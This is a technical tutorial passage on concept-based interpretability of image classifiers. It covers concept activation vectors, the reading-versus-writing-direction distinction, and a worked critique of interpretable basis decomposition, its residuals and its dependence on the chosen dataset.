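Net2Vec's segmentation vectors require pixel labels, which are slow to produce. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which can be built from a small set of example images. To build one for "striped", a researcher collects images of striped things and a set of random images, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations at a chosen layer, and uses the classifier's weights as the concept vector. Some of the paper's concept sets had only 30 images, found with a search engine.

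In a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues join the values at all locations into one long vector. A neuron can therefore have different weights in different parts of the image, whereas Net2Vec gives it the same weight everywhere. Yeh and colleagues note that interpretable basis decomposition derives its concept vectors by the same method, applied to the layer just before the class scores.

The recipe always produces a concept vector, even from a random set of images, as Kim and colleagues warn. A layer with 256 neurons on a 13-by-13 grid gives activations with 43,264 entries, and in a space that large, a flat boundary can separate almost any 30 images from any other 30. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images. They accept the concept only if a score for the network's sensitivity to it is consistent across the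 runs. Another check is to test the classifier on new images of the concept.

The choice of images also determines what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues trained a vector for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. The comparison set matters just as much. Stripes, dots and meshes differ from random photographs in similar ways, so their vectors overlap. To isolate what is particular to stripes, one can train against dots and meshes instead. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative vector.

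### Reading and writing directions

The neurons with large weights in a concept vector can be very different from the ones the concept affects. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings, where a surgeon who relied on classifier weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place. The argument applies to any linear classifier.

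Suppose the value of neuron 1 is the amount of sky plus the amount of glare in an image, and the value of neuron 2 is the amount of glare alone. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers the amount of sky exactly, so the ideal sky classifier has weights (1, −1) and relies on both neurons equally. But adding one unit of sky to an image changes the activation vector by (1, 0). Neuron 2 does not respond to sky at all, and the classifier uses it only to cancel the glare.

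The dot product of the activation vector with the reading direction, (1, −1), gives the amount of the concept. When that amount changes, the activation vector moves along the writing direction, (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues also give an example with random noise, in which the larger weight goes to a neuron that contains no information about the concept by itself. Examples with the concept have an average activation of (1.5, 0) and examples without it have an average of (−1.5, 0), so the concept affects only neuron 1. Within each group, the neurons have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so neuron 2 tends to be low when neuron 1 is high. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for neuron 1 alone and 0.04 for neuron 2 alone. The reading and writing directions are 63 degrees apart.

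There is a formula for getting from one to the other. If w is the reading direction, a is the activation vector and C is the covariance matrix of the activations over all examples, the writing direction s is

s = C w / var(w · a)

In the example, the difference between the groups adds 1.5² to the variance of neuron 1, so C has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying C by (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). The variance of the classifier's output is also 2.67, and dividing by it gives (1, 0), the correct answer. Each entry of s measures how strongly a neuron varies with the classifier's output. If a poor classifier's output tracks something other than the concept, the formula finds the writing direction of that instead.

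Haufe and colleagues point out that weights can be interpreted directly only if the neurons are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real recordings. It is also unlikely in a trained network, where many neurons respond to things that occur together.

The writing and reading directions can differ even without noise. If a layer writes one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away, the dot product with (1, 0) also picks up half of the second concept. Reading the first concept alone requires a vector perpendicular to the second concept's direction, such as (1, −0.58). When a layer has only rotated its concepts, as in the sky and grass example, the writing directions stay at right angles, so each concept can be read along the direction in which it is written.

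### Estimating the writing direction

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this distinction to concept activation vectors. They predicted each neuron's value from the label, whereas the usual classifier predicts the label from the activations. This gives what they call a pattern-based vector. For a yes-or-no label, it points in the direction of the mean activation vector with the concept minus the mean without it. In the noise example, this difference is (1.5, 0) − (−1.5, 0) = (3, 0), which again points along neuron 1.

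The difference of means also avoids a problem of scale. If one neuron's values are a thousand times larger than the others', a classifier can use that neuron with a tiny weight, so it can be almost absent from the concept vector even when it is the most relevant neuron. Rescaling the neurons' values before training helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip this step.

To test their method on concepts whose effect on the activations they could measure, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They found the true change in activation by comparing the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this change than the classifier's weights were. As expected, the classifier's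 weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. For the timestamps, the largest entries of the pattern-based vector belonged to neurons that responded to timestamps, while those of the classifier's vector included neurons that responded to other things.

The alignment result is less surprising than it looks, because when one adds a concept to images at random, the average change it causes equals the difference between the two group averages, apart from sampling error. The experiment therefore tests the difference of means under conditions that favour it. It also usefully confirms that classifier weights can be far from the writing direction in real networks.

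Natural photographs are harder because concepts occur together. Suppose that boats affect only neuron 1, water affects only neuron 2, and water is present in 90% of the images with boats and 10% of those without. The difference of means is (1, 0.8), which mixes the two concepts. A classifier trained to detect boats would learn (1, 0), since it needs only neuron 1, and in this case that is also the writing direction. The difference of means is therefore misleading when concepts are correlated, just as classifier weights are misleading when there is independent noise. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

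Which direction is better depends on what it is used for. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) explain in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that the reading direction shows where in an image a concept is present, while the writing direction shows how the network's output would change if there were more or less of it. Both are needed to work out how much a concept at a particular location contributed to a decision. Pahde and colleagues similarly recommend classifier weights for detecting a concept, and pattern-based vectors for measuring a network's sensitivity to it or removing its influence.

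A class weight vector is a reading direction, because the network takes its dot product with the activation vector to get the class score. Interpretable basis decomposition builds class weight vectors by combining the weight vectors of concept classifiers, which are also reading directions. A concept with a large share in this combination would not necessarily have a large effect if someone added it to the image.

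### Fitting a vector to each image

All of these methods assume that one vector is enough to represent a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, tested this by fitting a separate vector to each image. Their procedure closely follows Net2Vec's, learning one weight per filter to predict the concept's region, but it uses the filters' actual values instead of ones and zeros. If a network represents "car" in one way, the vectors from different car images should form one cluster. Several clusters would suggest that the network divides cars into kinds.

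Mikriukov and colleagues fitted vectors to 3,212 labelled regions in everyday photographs, covering 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals, in six networks. In the two networks designed to locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four image classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance groups. They suggest this is because the classifiers were trained on pictures dominated by one object and have coarse maps in their late layers.

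Vectors for different concepts also overlapped, and more than 20% of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept. Cars, trucks and buses were hard to separate in every network, partly because annotators had sometimes marked the same region as both a car and a truck, and because the label "truck" covered everything from vans to semi-trailers. This kind of overlap comes partly from human categories, and a better way of finding directions would not remove it.

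Vectors fitted to single images reproduced the labelled regions well, with an average IoU of roughly 0.55 to 0.75 in most layers. This is weak evidence about what the layers represent, since each vector was tested on the image it was fitted to. Late layers often have more filters than image locations, and then some set of weights can reproduce almost any region.

Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the single-image vectors within each cluster and used the best-fitting average for each image. This did about as well as Net2Vec's single vector, or slightly better. Averaging all of a concept's vectors into one did worse than Net2Vec, and about as well as a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 filters. The best single filter did worst. So one well-trained vector outlines common objects almost as well as several do, even though the vectors for individual images vary a great deal.

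The vectors can vary even if the network writes the concept in only one way. Each vector is a reading direction, fitted to separate one object from one background, so a different background requires a different vector. Suppose that a layer always writes "cat" along (1, 0). In one photograph the background varies along (1, 1), and the best vector for separating the cat from it is (1, −1). In another the background varies along (1, −1), and the best vector is (1, 1). These two vectors are at right angles, although the cat has the same effect on the activations in both photographs.

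Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on context and use it. For example, searching with the vector for a cat beside a monitor finds other cats beside monitors. But the dependence on context also makes the clusters ambiguous, because distant cars differ from near ones in their surroundings as well as their size. The researchers propose pasting the same object onto many random backgrounds and fitting one vector to all of the resulting images. If near and distant cars still formed separate clusters, the background could no longer explain the difference.

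## Interpretable basis decomposition step by step

A concept vector can show where in an image a network's activations indicate a lamp, but not whether the lamp contributed to the label the network chose. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) connected concepts to labels by writing each class weight vector as a sum of concept vectors. This is possible because both kinds of vector have one weight for each neuron in the same layer.

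The method gives each class its own small set of concepts, chosen from a shared list of candidates, because the concepts that identify a living room are mostly different from those that identify an airport.

### Learning the candidate concepts

Zhou and colleagues took the object and part labels from Broden and dropped every concept with fewer than 10 images. This left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images for training and testing. Leaving out Broden's scene labels prevents circular explanations, such as giving "kitchen" as a reason for the label "kitchen".

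They trained a logistic classifier for each concept, which takes the activation vector at a single location of the last convolutional layer and predicts the probability that the concept is present there. In ResNet-18, one of their networks, each image gives a 7-by-7 grid of 49 vectors, with 512 numbers in each. They shrank the labels to the same grid by giving each cell the labels of a single pixel. A cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small object can fall between the sampled pixels and disappear from the labels. Each concept has a separate classifier because a cell can have several labels at once.

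Most concepts are absent from most locations, so the researchers fixed the ratio at 20 negative examples for every positive one. They then used five rounds of hard negative mining, which retrains the classifier on the negative examples it is most likely to misclassify. A "sheep" classifier trained this way should learn to reject cows in other photographs, which Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation vectors did not have to do.

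Zhou and colleagues evaluated the classifiers by average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the test locations by the classifier's output and, at each location that contains the concept, notes what share of the locations up to that point contain it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the overall share of locations with the concept for a random one. The mean over all concepts was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50, all trained to recognise scenes. VGG16 and ResNet-18 both have 512 neurons in this layer, so the number of weights available does not explain the difference between them. These scores show that linear classifiers can detect most of the concepts fairly well, but, as with Olah's coloured shapes, they do not show that the network itself uses those concepts.

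The last step turns a classifier's weights v into a concept vector q:

q = (v − v̄) / |v − v̄|

The bars around v − v̄ denote the vector's length, so q always has length 1. Zhou and colleagues say this step removes the arbitrary scale of v, which depends on the training conditions. Dividing by the length is enough to do that, but subtracting v̄ also changes the direction. The paper does not define v̄ precisely. If v̄ is the average of all the concept classifiers' weights, subtracting it removes what the classifiers have in common, such as weight on neurons that respond to any object. If v̄ is the average of the entries of v, subtracting it makes the weights add up to zero, so raising all the neurons' values equally has no effect. Either way, q is not quite the direction whose precision the researchers measured.

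The scale of q does not affect its contribution to the sum, because doubling q would halve its coefficient. The standard length is useful mainly for comparing the coefficients of different concepts.

### Fitting the class weights

The decomposition of a class weight vector w into n concepts is

w = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + … + s_n q_n + r

Each coefficient s_i is the amount of concept vector q_i in the sum, and the residual r is the part of w not included in that sum. The aim is to choose the coefficients that make r as short as possible, which is a least-squares problem.

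Take a layer with only three neurons. The concept vector for "bed" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "lamp" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the class weight vector for "bedroom" is (2, 1.2, 1). Only "lamp" has any weight on the second neuron, so its coefficient must be 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. This already supplies 0.9 of the first entry, which leaves 1.1 for "bed". Neither concept has any weight on the third neuron, so the residual is (0, 0, 1):

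(2, 1.2, 1) = 1.1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

Larger problems can be solved with the formula s = C⁺w, where the columns of the matrix C are the concept vectors and C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C, a generalisation of the inverse to non-square matrices. If none of the concept vectors is a combination of the others, C⁺ equals (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, where Cᵀ is the transpose of C. In the example, the formula gives 1.1 and 1.5.

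Zhou and colleagues accept only positive coefficients, reasoning that people find the negation of a concept harder to understand than the concept. The pseudoinverse formula does not enforce this restriction. If the first class weight were 0.4 instead of 2, the formula would return −0.5 for "bed" and 1.5 for "lamp". Replacing −0.5 with zero would not give the best allowed fit, because 1.5 was the best coefficient for "lamp" only in combination with −0.5 for "bed". Non-negative least squares finds the best fit among coefficients that are zero or above, which here are zero for "bed" and 1.2 for "lamp". The residual then has a length of 1.08, compared with 1.12 if "lamp" had stayed at 1.5.

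The restriction makes explanations easier to read, but it also hides evidence against a label. For example, a network may well treat a bed as evidence against the label "office". The decomposition of "office" cannot include a negative amount of "bed", so this evidence will mostly end up in the residual.

The method also has to choose a small set of concepts to include. In a 512-dimensional space, any 512 linearly independent vectors, even random ones, reproduce w exactly if the coefficients can have either sign. A small residual is therefore informative only when the list of concepts is short. But there are about 10 quadrillion ways to choose seven concepts out of 660, which is far too many to try.

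Zhou and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which adds one concept at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining candidate together with the concepts already chosen, refits all the coefficients, and keeps the candidate that leaves the shortest residual. Choosing seven concepts this way takes about 4,600 small fits. In the bedroom example, "bed" alone has a coefficient of 2 and leaves a residual of length 1.56, while "lamp" alone has a coefficient of 2.16 and leaves a residual of length 1.33. The search therefore picks "lamp" first. When it adds "bed", the coefficient of "lamp" falls from 2.16 to 1.5, because the two vectors overlap and "bed" now accounts for part of what "lamp" had fitted alone.

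A coefficient thus depends on the other concepts in the set, whereas the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues measure a class's sensitivity to one concept at a time. Fitting concepts together avoids counting the same evidence twice, but adding or removing a candidate can change the apparent importance of all the others.

Greedy search does not always find the best set of concepts. Suppose the weights for "classroom" are (1, 1, 0), and the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "desk", (0, 1, 0) for "blackboard" and (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) for "clock". The vectors for "desk" and "blackboard" add up to the class weights exactly, but the search takes "clock" first because it is the best single match. After two steps, the explanation is 1.2 parts clock and 0.2 parts desk (or blackboard, which fits equally well), with a residual of length 0.45. The search needs a third step to add the missing concept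 and reduce the coefficient of "clock" to zero. Concepts that tend to appear alongside several important ones are the most likely to be wrongly selected in this way.

The paper gives no rule for when to stop adding concepts, beyond aiming to use few. Yeh and colleagues describe the problem as non-negative least squares with a fixed limit on the number of concepts. A limit of seven would fit the paper's leading example, a topiary garden, where the shares of seven concepts and the residual add up to 99.99%.

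### From class weights to the class score

The class score is w · a + b, where a is the image's activation vector and b is the bias. Replacing w with its decomposition gives

score = s_1 (q_1 · a) + … + s_n (q_n · a) + r · a + b

Each of the first n terms is the contribution of one concept. The next term is the residual's contribution, and the bias is the same for every image. Suppose an image of a bedroom has the activation vector (1, 2, 1). The reading along "bed" is 1, so "bed" contributes 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. The reading along "lamp" is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so "lamp" contributes 1.5 × 2.2 = 3.3. The residual contributes 1.0. These three contributions add up to 5.4, which equals w · a.

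Zhou and colleagues write that, as a vector decomposition, "each explanation is faithful to the network". This is true in the sense that the parts add up exactly to the score. But they would add up for any choice of vectors, including random ones, because the residual makes up the difference. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct, and they need separate support.

A concept with a positive coefficient can still lower the score for an image, because concept vectors can have negative entries and the reading q · a is therefore sometimes negative. The percentages for the remaining terms then add up to more than 100.

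A concept's contribution can also differ from the amount by which the score would fall if the concept disappeared from the image. That fall depends on the concept's writing direction, the direction in which its presence changes the activation vector. Suppose that adding one unit of bed to an image changes the activation vector by (1, 0, 0.5). The score rises by 2.5, but the decomposition assigns only 1.1 of this to "bed", with 0.9 going to "lamp", whose vector overlaps with the change, and 0.5 to the residual. Least squares makes the residual perpendicular to every concept vector with a positive coefficient, but the residual's contribution can still vary with those concepts.

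Only differences between class scores affect the prediction, because the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives the same result if every score rises or falls by the same amount. Adding (0, 0, −1) to the weight vector of every class would therefore leave all the predictions unchanged, but the weights for "bedroom" would become (2, 1.2, 0) and the residual would vanish. So two networks that always make the same predictions can have different decompositions. Someone who wants to know why a network chose "bedroom" over "hotel room" could decompose the difference between the two class weight vectors, which does not change when the same vector is added to both. Zhou and colleagues decompose each class separately, so their method explains what makes up a score more directly than why it was the highest.

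### The sense in which the result is a basis

In the three-neuron example, "bed", "lamp" and the residual are a basis in the strict sense, since every activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. In ResNet-18, the seven concept vectors and the residual are only eight vectors in a 512-dimensional space, so they are a basis just for the subspace they span. That is enough to explain the score, because the subspace contains w, and a change in the activations at right angles to it doesn't affect the score. The set also differs from class to class, unlike the neuron basis or a rotated version of it.

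The vectors in the set are usually not at right angles to each other, so the score can be split in more than one way. One could equally well decompose the activation vector instead of the class weights. In the example, (1, 2, 1) equals −0.5 times "bed" plus 2.5 times "lamp" plus (0, 0, 1). The dot products of these parts with w also add up to 5.4, but the individual contributions are different.

| | Bed | Lamp | Residual | Total |
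|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the class weights | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Decomposing the activation vector | −1.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

The two rows would be identical if the concept vectors were at right angles to each other, but here "bed" counts in favour of the label in one row and against it in the other. The first row treats the concept vectors as reading directions and the second as writing directions. Since Zhou and colleagues get their vectors from classifiers, decomposing the weights seems more consistent.

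Some later methods decompose the activations instead. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, and writes an image's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for concept names. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)* (2025) also uses CLIP, and splits an image's vector into one part per concept. Each part is a non-negative combination of several directions, which keeps the original method's preference for positive amounts.

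Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, encountered the overlap when they compared interpretable basis decomposition with their own method. Their framework divides a network's output among concepts using a "context vector", which describes how the output depends on the activations for a given input. They multiplied each concept's reading by the matching entry of the pseudoinverse applied to the context vector. When the context vector is the class weights, this reproduces the first row of the table. As they point out, their adaptation does not guarantee positive values, for the same reason that the pseudoinverse does not guarantee positive coefficients.

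### Turning each term into a heatmap

Networks such as ResNet-18 produce the final activation vector by global average pooling, which averages the activation vectors at all locations in the last convolutional layer. Because the dot product with an average is the average of the dot products, a concept's contribution to the score is the average of its contributions at each location. The contributions at each location form a heatmap.

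Suppose the image in the example has only two locations, with activation vectors (2, 1, 0) on the left and (0, 3, 2) on the right. Their average is (1, 2, 1), as before.

| | Bed | Lamp | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Right | 0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Average | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

All the evidence for "bed" comes from the left and all the residual's from the right, while both sides contribute to "lamp". The totals for the two locations, 5.2 and 5.6, make up the class activation map (CAM). *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Zhou, 2018) describes this earlier technique as a way to locate the image regions specific to a class. A CAM shows how much each region adds to the score for "bedroom" but not what the network responded to there. The separate heatmaps, each multiplied by its coefficient, add up to the CAM when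 the residual is included.

A concept's heatmap differs from its classifier's output in two ways. The heatmap leaves out the bias that the classifier adds, and it uses q, from which the researchers have subtracted v̄. The heatmap can therefore be positive for "lamp" at a location where the classifier would detect no lamp.

### Class activation maps and single neurons as extreme cases

Zhou and colleagues point out that two simpler explanations fit the same formula. One is a CAM, which does not change the basis. In effect it uses a single vector, w itself, so there is one term and no residual. In the example, that term is 5.4 and its only label is "bedroom".

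The opposite extreme uses the neuron axes as the concept vectors for every class. Each neuron's coefficient is then its class weight, and its contribution is that weight times its value. In the example, the three neurons contribute 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0. Zhou and colleagues named the neurons with Network Dissection, ranked them by contribution, and showed a heatmap for each of the top-ranked ones. Counting every neuron again leaves no residual, but ResNet-18 has 512 of them, so the few shown in an explanation may account for little of the score. Many neurons also match no concept well, and some class weights are negative.

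Interpretable basis decomposition lies between these extremes. It produces a short list of terms with better names, but the list is incomplete, and the residual measures how much it leaves out. Like Net2Vec, the method represents a concept as a weighted combination of neurons, so a concept spread over 16 neurons appears as one term instead of 16.

### Networks with several layers after the last convolution

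AlexNet and VGG16 have further layers with nonlinear functions between the last convolutional layer and the class scores, instead of computing the scores directly from averaged activations. No single weight vector therefore connects the last convolutional layer to a class. For these networks, Zhou and colleagues followed Grad-CAM, an extension of CAM, and used the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each value in the layer changed slightly. Averaging the gradient over all locations gives one number per neuron, and the resulting vector replaces w. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

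The gradient depends on the image, and so does everything computed from it. In ResNet-18, two photographs of bedrooms share the same concepts and coefficients and differ only in their readings. In the gradient version, each photograph needs its own search and gets its own set of concepts, so the class "bedroom" no longer has a single decomposition.

The score identity also no longer holds in general. Suppose that a layer has one neuron and two locations, with values 3 and 1, and that the class score is twice the first value minus the second, which is 5. The gradients are 2 and −1, which average 0.5. The Grad-CAM heatmap values are therefore 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2 instead of 5. The concept terms still add up exactly to the heatmap, but not to the score, so the gradient version explains an approximation of the network's decision.

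The standard form of Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU to the finished heatmap, as Sicre (2023) explains in *Visual interpretability*. Zhou and colleagues leave this step out of their formula, as the decomposition requires. If two concepts contribute 3 and −1 at some location, their sum is 2, but applying a ReLU to each contribution first would make it 3.

To compare whole classes across networks without using gradients, the researchers replaced the later layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with average pooling and a single linear layer, then retrained the networks. This gives every class a fixed weight vector, but the comparisons describe the modified networks, not the originals.

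### Examples from scene classifiers

The whole-class comparisons mostly look sensible. All the networks used "shoe" for the class "shoe shop". VGG16 added "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet added "glass" and "check-in-desk". In ResNet-18, several outdoor classes shared the concept "cliff" with different coefficients. Zhou and colleagues treat a larger coefficient as a sign that the concept is more important to the class. This is only roughly right, because a concept's contribution is its coefficient times the reading along its vector, so a concept with a large coefficient contributes little if its readings are usually small.

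For a single image, the explanation lists the concepts that contribute most to the score. These were the concepts' shares of the score for a photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden":

| Term | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 20.99% |
| Palm | 7.57% |
| Tail | 6.60% |
| Brush | 5.72% |
| Sculpture | 5.17% |
| Sheep | 4.53% |
| Flower | 3.44% |
| Residual | 45.97% |

"Hedge" and "sculpture" are expected, but "tail" and "sheep" are more interesting. Gardeners often cut topiary into animal shapes, so the network may have learned to detect animal shapes made of leaves. But clipped foliage also looks rather like wool, and the "sheep" vector may be responding to that. The search cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only finds which of the 660 candidate vectors best fits the class weights and reports that vector's name.

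Another photograph showed a table covered with playing cards, and the correct label was "recreation room". ResNet-18 classified it as an art school, and the main concepts were "hand", "paper" and "drawing". VGG16 classified it as a cafeteria, based on "table", "chair" and "map". The decomposition seems useful here because it makes both mistakes understandable, since cards laid out on a table look somewhat like drawings or a map.

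The two most striking examples are correct predictions. VGG16 and ResNet-18 both recognised a crosswalk, but "airplane" was among the three largest contributions to VGG16's prediction. VGG16 also recognised a market partly because of "sofa". The concepts for ResNet-18 were more relevant. Zhou and colleagues conclude that VGG16 "may be right for the wrong reasons in some cases".

That is possible, but there are other explanations. Aeroplanes in photographs often stand on tarmac with painted lines, and a classifier could learn to use the tarmac as a clue. Its vector would then respond to a marked road, and the heatmap would show this even if the classifier detected no aeroplane. VGG16's concept classifiers were also less precise than ResNet-18's, so its explanations would contain more odd labels even if both networks relied on the same evidence. The explanations were also computed differently,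 using gradients for VGG16 and fixed class weights for ResNet-18. Applying VGG16's "airplane" vector to photographs of empty runways would help show whether it responds to aeroplanes or to the ground beneath them.

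## How much of a decision the labelled concepts explain

Even if every name in an explanation, such as "airplane", were right, the named concepts would account for only part of the score. For scene classification with ResNet-50, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% with their list of 660 candidate concepts. They take this to suggest that the concepts in the explanations don't account for most of the network's behaviour. How well the figure supports that conclusion depends on what it is a percentage of.

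### What the 65.9% measures

Zhou and colleagues do not define the figure. They call it the "magnitude of the residual", which suggests the length of the residual vector relative to the class weight vector. But when they explain single images, they give the residual as a percentage of the score, and a conclusion about the network's behaviour fits that reading better.

The residual's share of the class weight vector's length can differ a lot from its share of an image's score. In the three-neuron bedroom example, the class weight vector (2, 1.2, 1) has length 2.54 and the residual (0, 0, 1) has length 1, so the residual is 39% as long. For the image with activation vector (1, 2, 1), the residual contributes 1.0 of a score of 5.4, or 18.5%. Only the share of the score changes from image to image. It is zero for activation vector (2, 1, 0) and 53% for (1, 2, 5).

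The two measures can move in opposite directions when a concept is added. With "lamp" as the only concept, the residual is (0.70, −0.53, 1), which is 52% of the length but contributes only 12% of the score because its negative entry cancels much of the rest. Adding "bed" cuts the residual to 39% of the length but raises its share of the score to 18.5%. The greedy search chooses concepts to shorten the residual vector, so an extra concept can leave a particular image's score less well explained.

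If 65.9% is a share of length, it also understates the concepts' contribution. The residual is at right angles to the sum of the concept terms, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the class weight vector. A residual with 65.9% of the length has 43% of the squared length, which leaves 57% for the concepts. The concepts' part is then the longer of the two, and "most of the behavior" would be an overstatement. If 65.9% is a share of the score, the concepts account for only about a third of it on average. The paper's two illustrated examples, with residuals of 46% for the topiary garden and 40% for a living room, would then be better explained than is typical.

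In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) cite 65.9% as the share that interpretable basis decomposition can explain, but Zhou and colleagues reported it as the share the method cannot explain.

### How overlapping concepts divide the credit

The contributions of individual concepts are less stable than the residual. In the bedroom example, "lamp" accounts for 88% of the score when it is the only concept and 61% once "bed" joins it. Now suppose that the list of candidates also includes "pillow", with the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), which lies between the other two. The greedy search picks "pillow" first, then "bed", and the fit is

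(2, 1.2, 1) = 2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

"Lamp" has nothing left to add, so it drops out of the explanation.

| Concepts in the explanation | Bed | Lamp | Pillow | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | – | 88% | – | 12% |
| Lamp and bed | 20% | 61% | – | 19% |
| Pillow and bed | 7% | – | 74% | 19% |

The last two rows describe the same network, image and residual, and differ only in whether someone had labelled pillows. A reader would conclude from the second row that the network recognises bedrooms mainly by their lamps, but from the third that lamps do not matter.

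This happens because the vectors overlap, as they are likely to when concepts occur together in photographs. The search order adds to the problem because it affects which set of concepts the search selects, although refitting the coefficients at every step means that the order cannot change the result for a given set. It seems safest to read a large contribution as evidence that the network uses that concept or something closely related to it.

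### What ends up in the residual

Zhou and colleagues describe the unexplained behaviour as "orthogonal to the explained concepts". Least squares guarantees this for the concepts with positive coefficients in a class's decomposition, but the unexplained behaviour is not orthogonal to the hundreds of other candidates for that class.

The residual can contain evidence for concepts that the search has not yet added. In the bedroom example, when "lamp" is the only concept added, the dot product of the residual with the "bed" vector is 0.70, so the residual contains some unlabelled evidence for "bed". A search that stops after a few concepts will usually leave some of this evidence unlabelled.

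Because coefficients cannot be negative, evidence *against* a label also ends up in the residual. In the version of the example where the first class weight is 0.4 and "bed" drops out, the dot product of the residual with "bed" is −0.32. If the reading along "bed" rose while the reading along "lamp" and the third neuron's value stayed the same, the score would fall, but the explanation could not include this effect.

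Negative evidence seems to be common in scene classifiers. ELUDE, a method by Ramaswamy and colleagues, also splits a prediction into a labelled part and a remainder, but it allows negative weights. It fits a linear model that predicts the network's chosen label directly from human annotations of what is in each image. For a ResNet-18 that sorts scenes into 16 groups, the linear model showed that sky counts against shops and restaurants and that beds count against workplaces. For indoor sports and leisure, the only attribute with any weight was sky, which lowered the score, so a method restricted to positive evidence could not explain that group with any of the labelled attributes.

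The labels were still insufficient when negative weights were allowed. The linear model used up to 112 attributes and matched the network's choice among the 16 groups for 46.2% of images. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 78.0% by fitting a linear model to the network's own activations on the same images. On the easier task of telling indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough to match 95.7% of the network's answers, against a ceiling of 97.7%.

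These percentages count matching predictions, so they are not comparable with a 65.9% residual. The 16 groups in the average also vary widely. The attributes recovered 99% of the network's "home or hotel" predictions but none of its predictions for seven other groups, perhaps partly because the annotated images contain many more homes. Still, ELUDE is useful independent evidence that a list of ordinary objects and parts explains coarse distinctions well and finer ones much less well.

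### Changing the list of concepts

Whereas the pillow example changes one candidate, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the whole set of labelled images. They explained the same ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, first with images from ADE20k and then with images from Pascal, both part of Broden.

A simple method that predicts the network's label from the concepts present gave different explanations with different datasets. For "hockey arena", the explanation was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The Pascal explanation for "corn field" included "dog". Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and the researchers suspect that differences like this cause many of the changes in the explanations.

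They also labelled 123 single neurons with both collections, and 60 of them received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

The result for concept activation vectors matters most here, because interpretable basis decomposition gets its vectors in much the same way. For each of 32 reasonably common concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each of the two collections. Each vector usually detected the concept well on images from its own collection, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged only 0.078 and was slightly negative for "rock".

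Reading directions depend partly on what else varies in the training images, so two nearly perpendicular vectors for rocks don't necessarily mean that the network represents rocks in two ways. But the decomposition uses these vectors, so its results differ depending on which one it is given. The researchers did not run this comparison on interpretable basis decomposition. Hard negative mining might make its vectors more consistent, but is unlikely to eliminate the problem.

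They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. This seems right, and it should reduce odd results such as dogs in corn fields. But it does not help us choose between "lamp" and "pillow" when both are common in the training data.

### Why a small residual would not prove the names right

The residual depends only on the concept vectors, not on their names, so swapping the labels "hedge" and "sofa" would leave every residual unchanged. A longer list of concepts may shrink the residual, but that would not show that the labels are correct.

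A long enough list of vectors can remove the residual regardless of what they represent, and 660 vectors are enough to span ResNet-18's 512 dimensions. The vectors may not fit every class exactly because negative coefficients are banned, but the ban doesn't make the fit depend on what the vectors represent. ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in this layer, so 660 vectors leave at least 1,388 dimensions uncovered. Some of the 65.9% may reflect this larger space.

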